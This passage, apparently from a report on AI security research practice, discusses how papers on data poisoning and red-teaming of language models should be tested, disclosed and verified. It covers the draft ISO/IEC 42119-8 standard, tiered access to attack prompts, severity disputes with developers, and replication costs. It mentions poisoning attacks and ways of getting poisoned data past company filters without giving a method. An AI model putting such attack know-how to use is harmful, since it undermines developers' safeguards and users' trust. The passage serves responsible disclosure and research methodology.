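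Authors can start to tell these explanations apart by training open models of several sizes and reporting how many poisoned documents each one needs. They would still have to extrapolate to the largest commercial models, whose developers may filter the training data and add further safety training. Only a developer can run the decisive test on those models, so a claim about them requires the developer's cooperation. Without that test, the paper should claim its success rate only for the model sizes it tested.

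Full release of a data-poisoning paper is reasonable if the experiment uses a harmless behaviour and a known method, since the hazard is then lower. If the paper describes a new way to get poisoned data past a company's filters, the authors should treat that part as a fixable flaw and tell the affected companies before publishing. Maple and colleagues exclude data poisoning from their benchmark, so their procedures don't include a ready-made test for it.

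### What ISO/IEC 42119-8 will cover

The main international standard in preparation, ISO/IEC 42119-8, will probably leave out training-data attacks too. It is a technical specification on testing generative AI systems that take text and return text. The proposal, which the British standards body BSI published as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, includes red teaming with prompts but excludes data poisoning.

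According to the proposal, organisations currently test these systems inconsistently, and a shared approach would make results easier to reproduce and compare. But the planned specification would not set quantitative rules, such as a minimum number of prompts, so two papers might both follow it even if one tested 30 requests and the other 3,000. A venue that wanted intervals of a certain width would have to add its own rule.

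The work is at an early stage. Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025 (stage 10.60), according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* from the Serbian standards institute, ISS. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, from the German standards body DIN, gives 12 September 2025 as the project's start date. Singapore promoted the document at an international meeting in April 2026, and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) called it the first international standard of its kind. In mid-2026, ISO still listed it as a newly registered project (stage 20.00), although a working group had prepared a draft.

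The specification may eventually include rules on disclosure. Maple and colleagues report that MLCommons took part in a joint expert contribution on the subject, but they don't say whether the drafters accepted it.

Authors can get advice on testing before the specification is available. An international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance on evaluation in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October, the software security non-profit OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which sets out an eight-phase method that emphasises reproducible findings.

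### Objections to restricted evidence

Controlled access tends to favour people with the right employer. Partnership on AI warns that vetting readers may lead to accusations of gatekeeping. Companies already run similar checks for access to their models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers "qualifying security professionals" three levels of access to models with fewer restrictions. Applicants ask for the level that suits their work. A talented amateur may struggle to qualify, even if they could test an attack better than many professionals.

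Levels of access can help if the lowest one is easy to enter. Many people could read logs with the dangerous passages removed, but only a few could handle the prompt. The body that controls access should be independent of the authors and the developer. It could judge applicants by their work on a harmless practice attack instead of their job title, explain its refusals and publish how many people it refuses. Some capable people would still be refused, which is a good reason to keep the strictest row for very few attacks.

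Developers may also suppress a finding or give it a low grade. Even the CJS rule against lowering a provisional level offers little protection if the developer chooses the scores that determine that level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose independent appeals in which a developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would have to count that decision in published statistics. They also want standards bodies to turn the companies' drafts into a single standard that no vendor controls.

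Authors, unlike developers, have an incentive to grade a finding as severe, because that brings more attention and perhaps a larger bounty. The fairest arrangement is to publish the authors' grade and the developer's grade, with the reasons for each, and let a third party settle large differences. Authors should also avoid agreements that give the developer a veto. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, as asking why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement to tell an organisation what was wrong with it.

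Small teams may be unable to pay for outside replication. Partnership on AI raises a similar worry about internal reviews, which large organisations can afford more easily. Much of the cost is likely to come from having people read the replies. In the invented paper, the auditor's first test produced 400 replies, which would take a specialist about 33 hours to read at five minutes each. A test of 30 requests, each run with and without the attack, would produce 60 replies and take five hours to read, and it could still show whether the attack usually works.

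Low-hazard papers wouldn't need this test. For the others, conferences, governments or a fund that developers pay into could cover the cost, as long as the payer can't choose the tester or block the verdict. If no tester is available, authors should still be able to publish the claim without the dangerous details, clearly labelled as unreplicated. Otherwise the requirement would mostly stop people without money from publishing.

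Secrecy can also hide weak work, which is the hardest objection to answer. Authors who withhold their prompts and replies avoid the criticism an open paper would receive, and they may look responsible for doing so. Requiring the eight items would expose some weak papers, such as those that have no baseline or give the rival method only one try, but it wouldn't expose invented data or a judge that nobody has checked properly.

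Authors who keep an attack secret should have to do more to earn readers' trust. Before publication, they could deposit their complete records with an outside body and publish a hash of them. Maple and colleagues recommend similar measures, including secure evidence stores, confidential appendices and timestamped submissions, which also protect the authors' credit for the discovery. They argue that verification should not depend on a developer's word alone, and the same should apply to researchers who report an attack. A claim that a secret attack is severe is a good reason to test it quickly, but until an outsider has run the attack, reviewers should give the claim less weight than a result that anyone can check.
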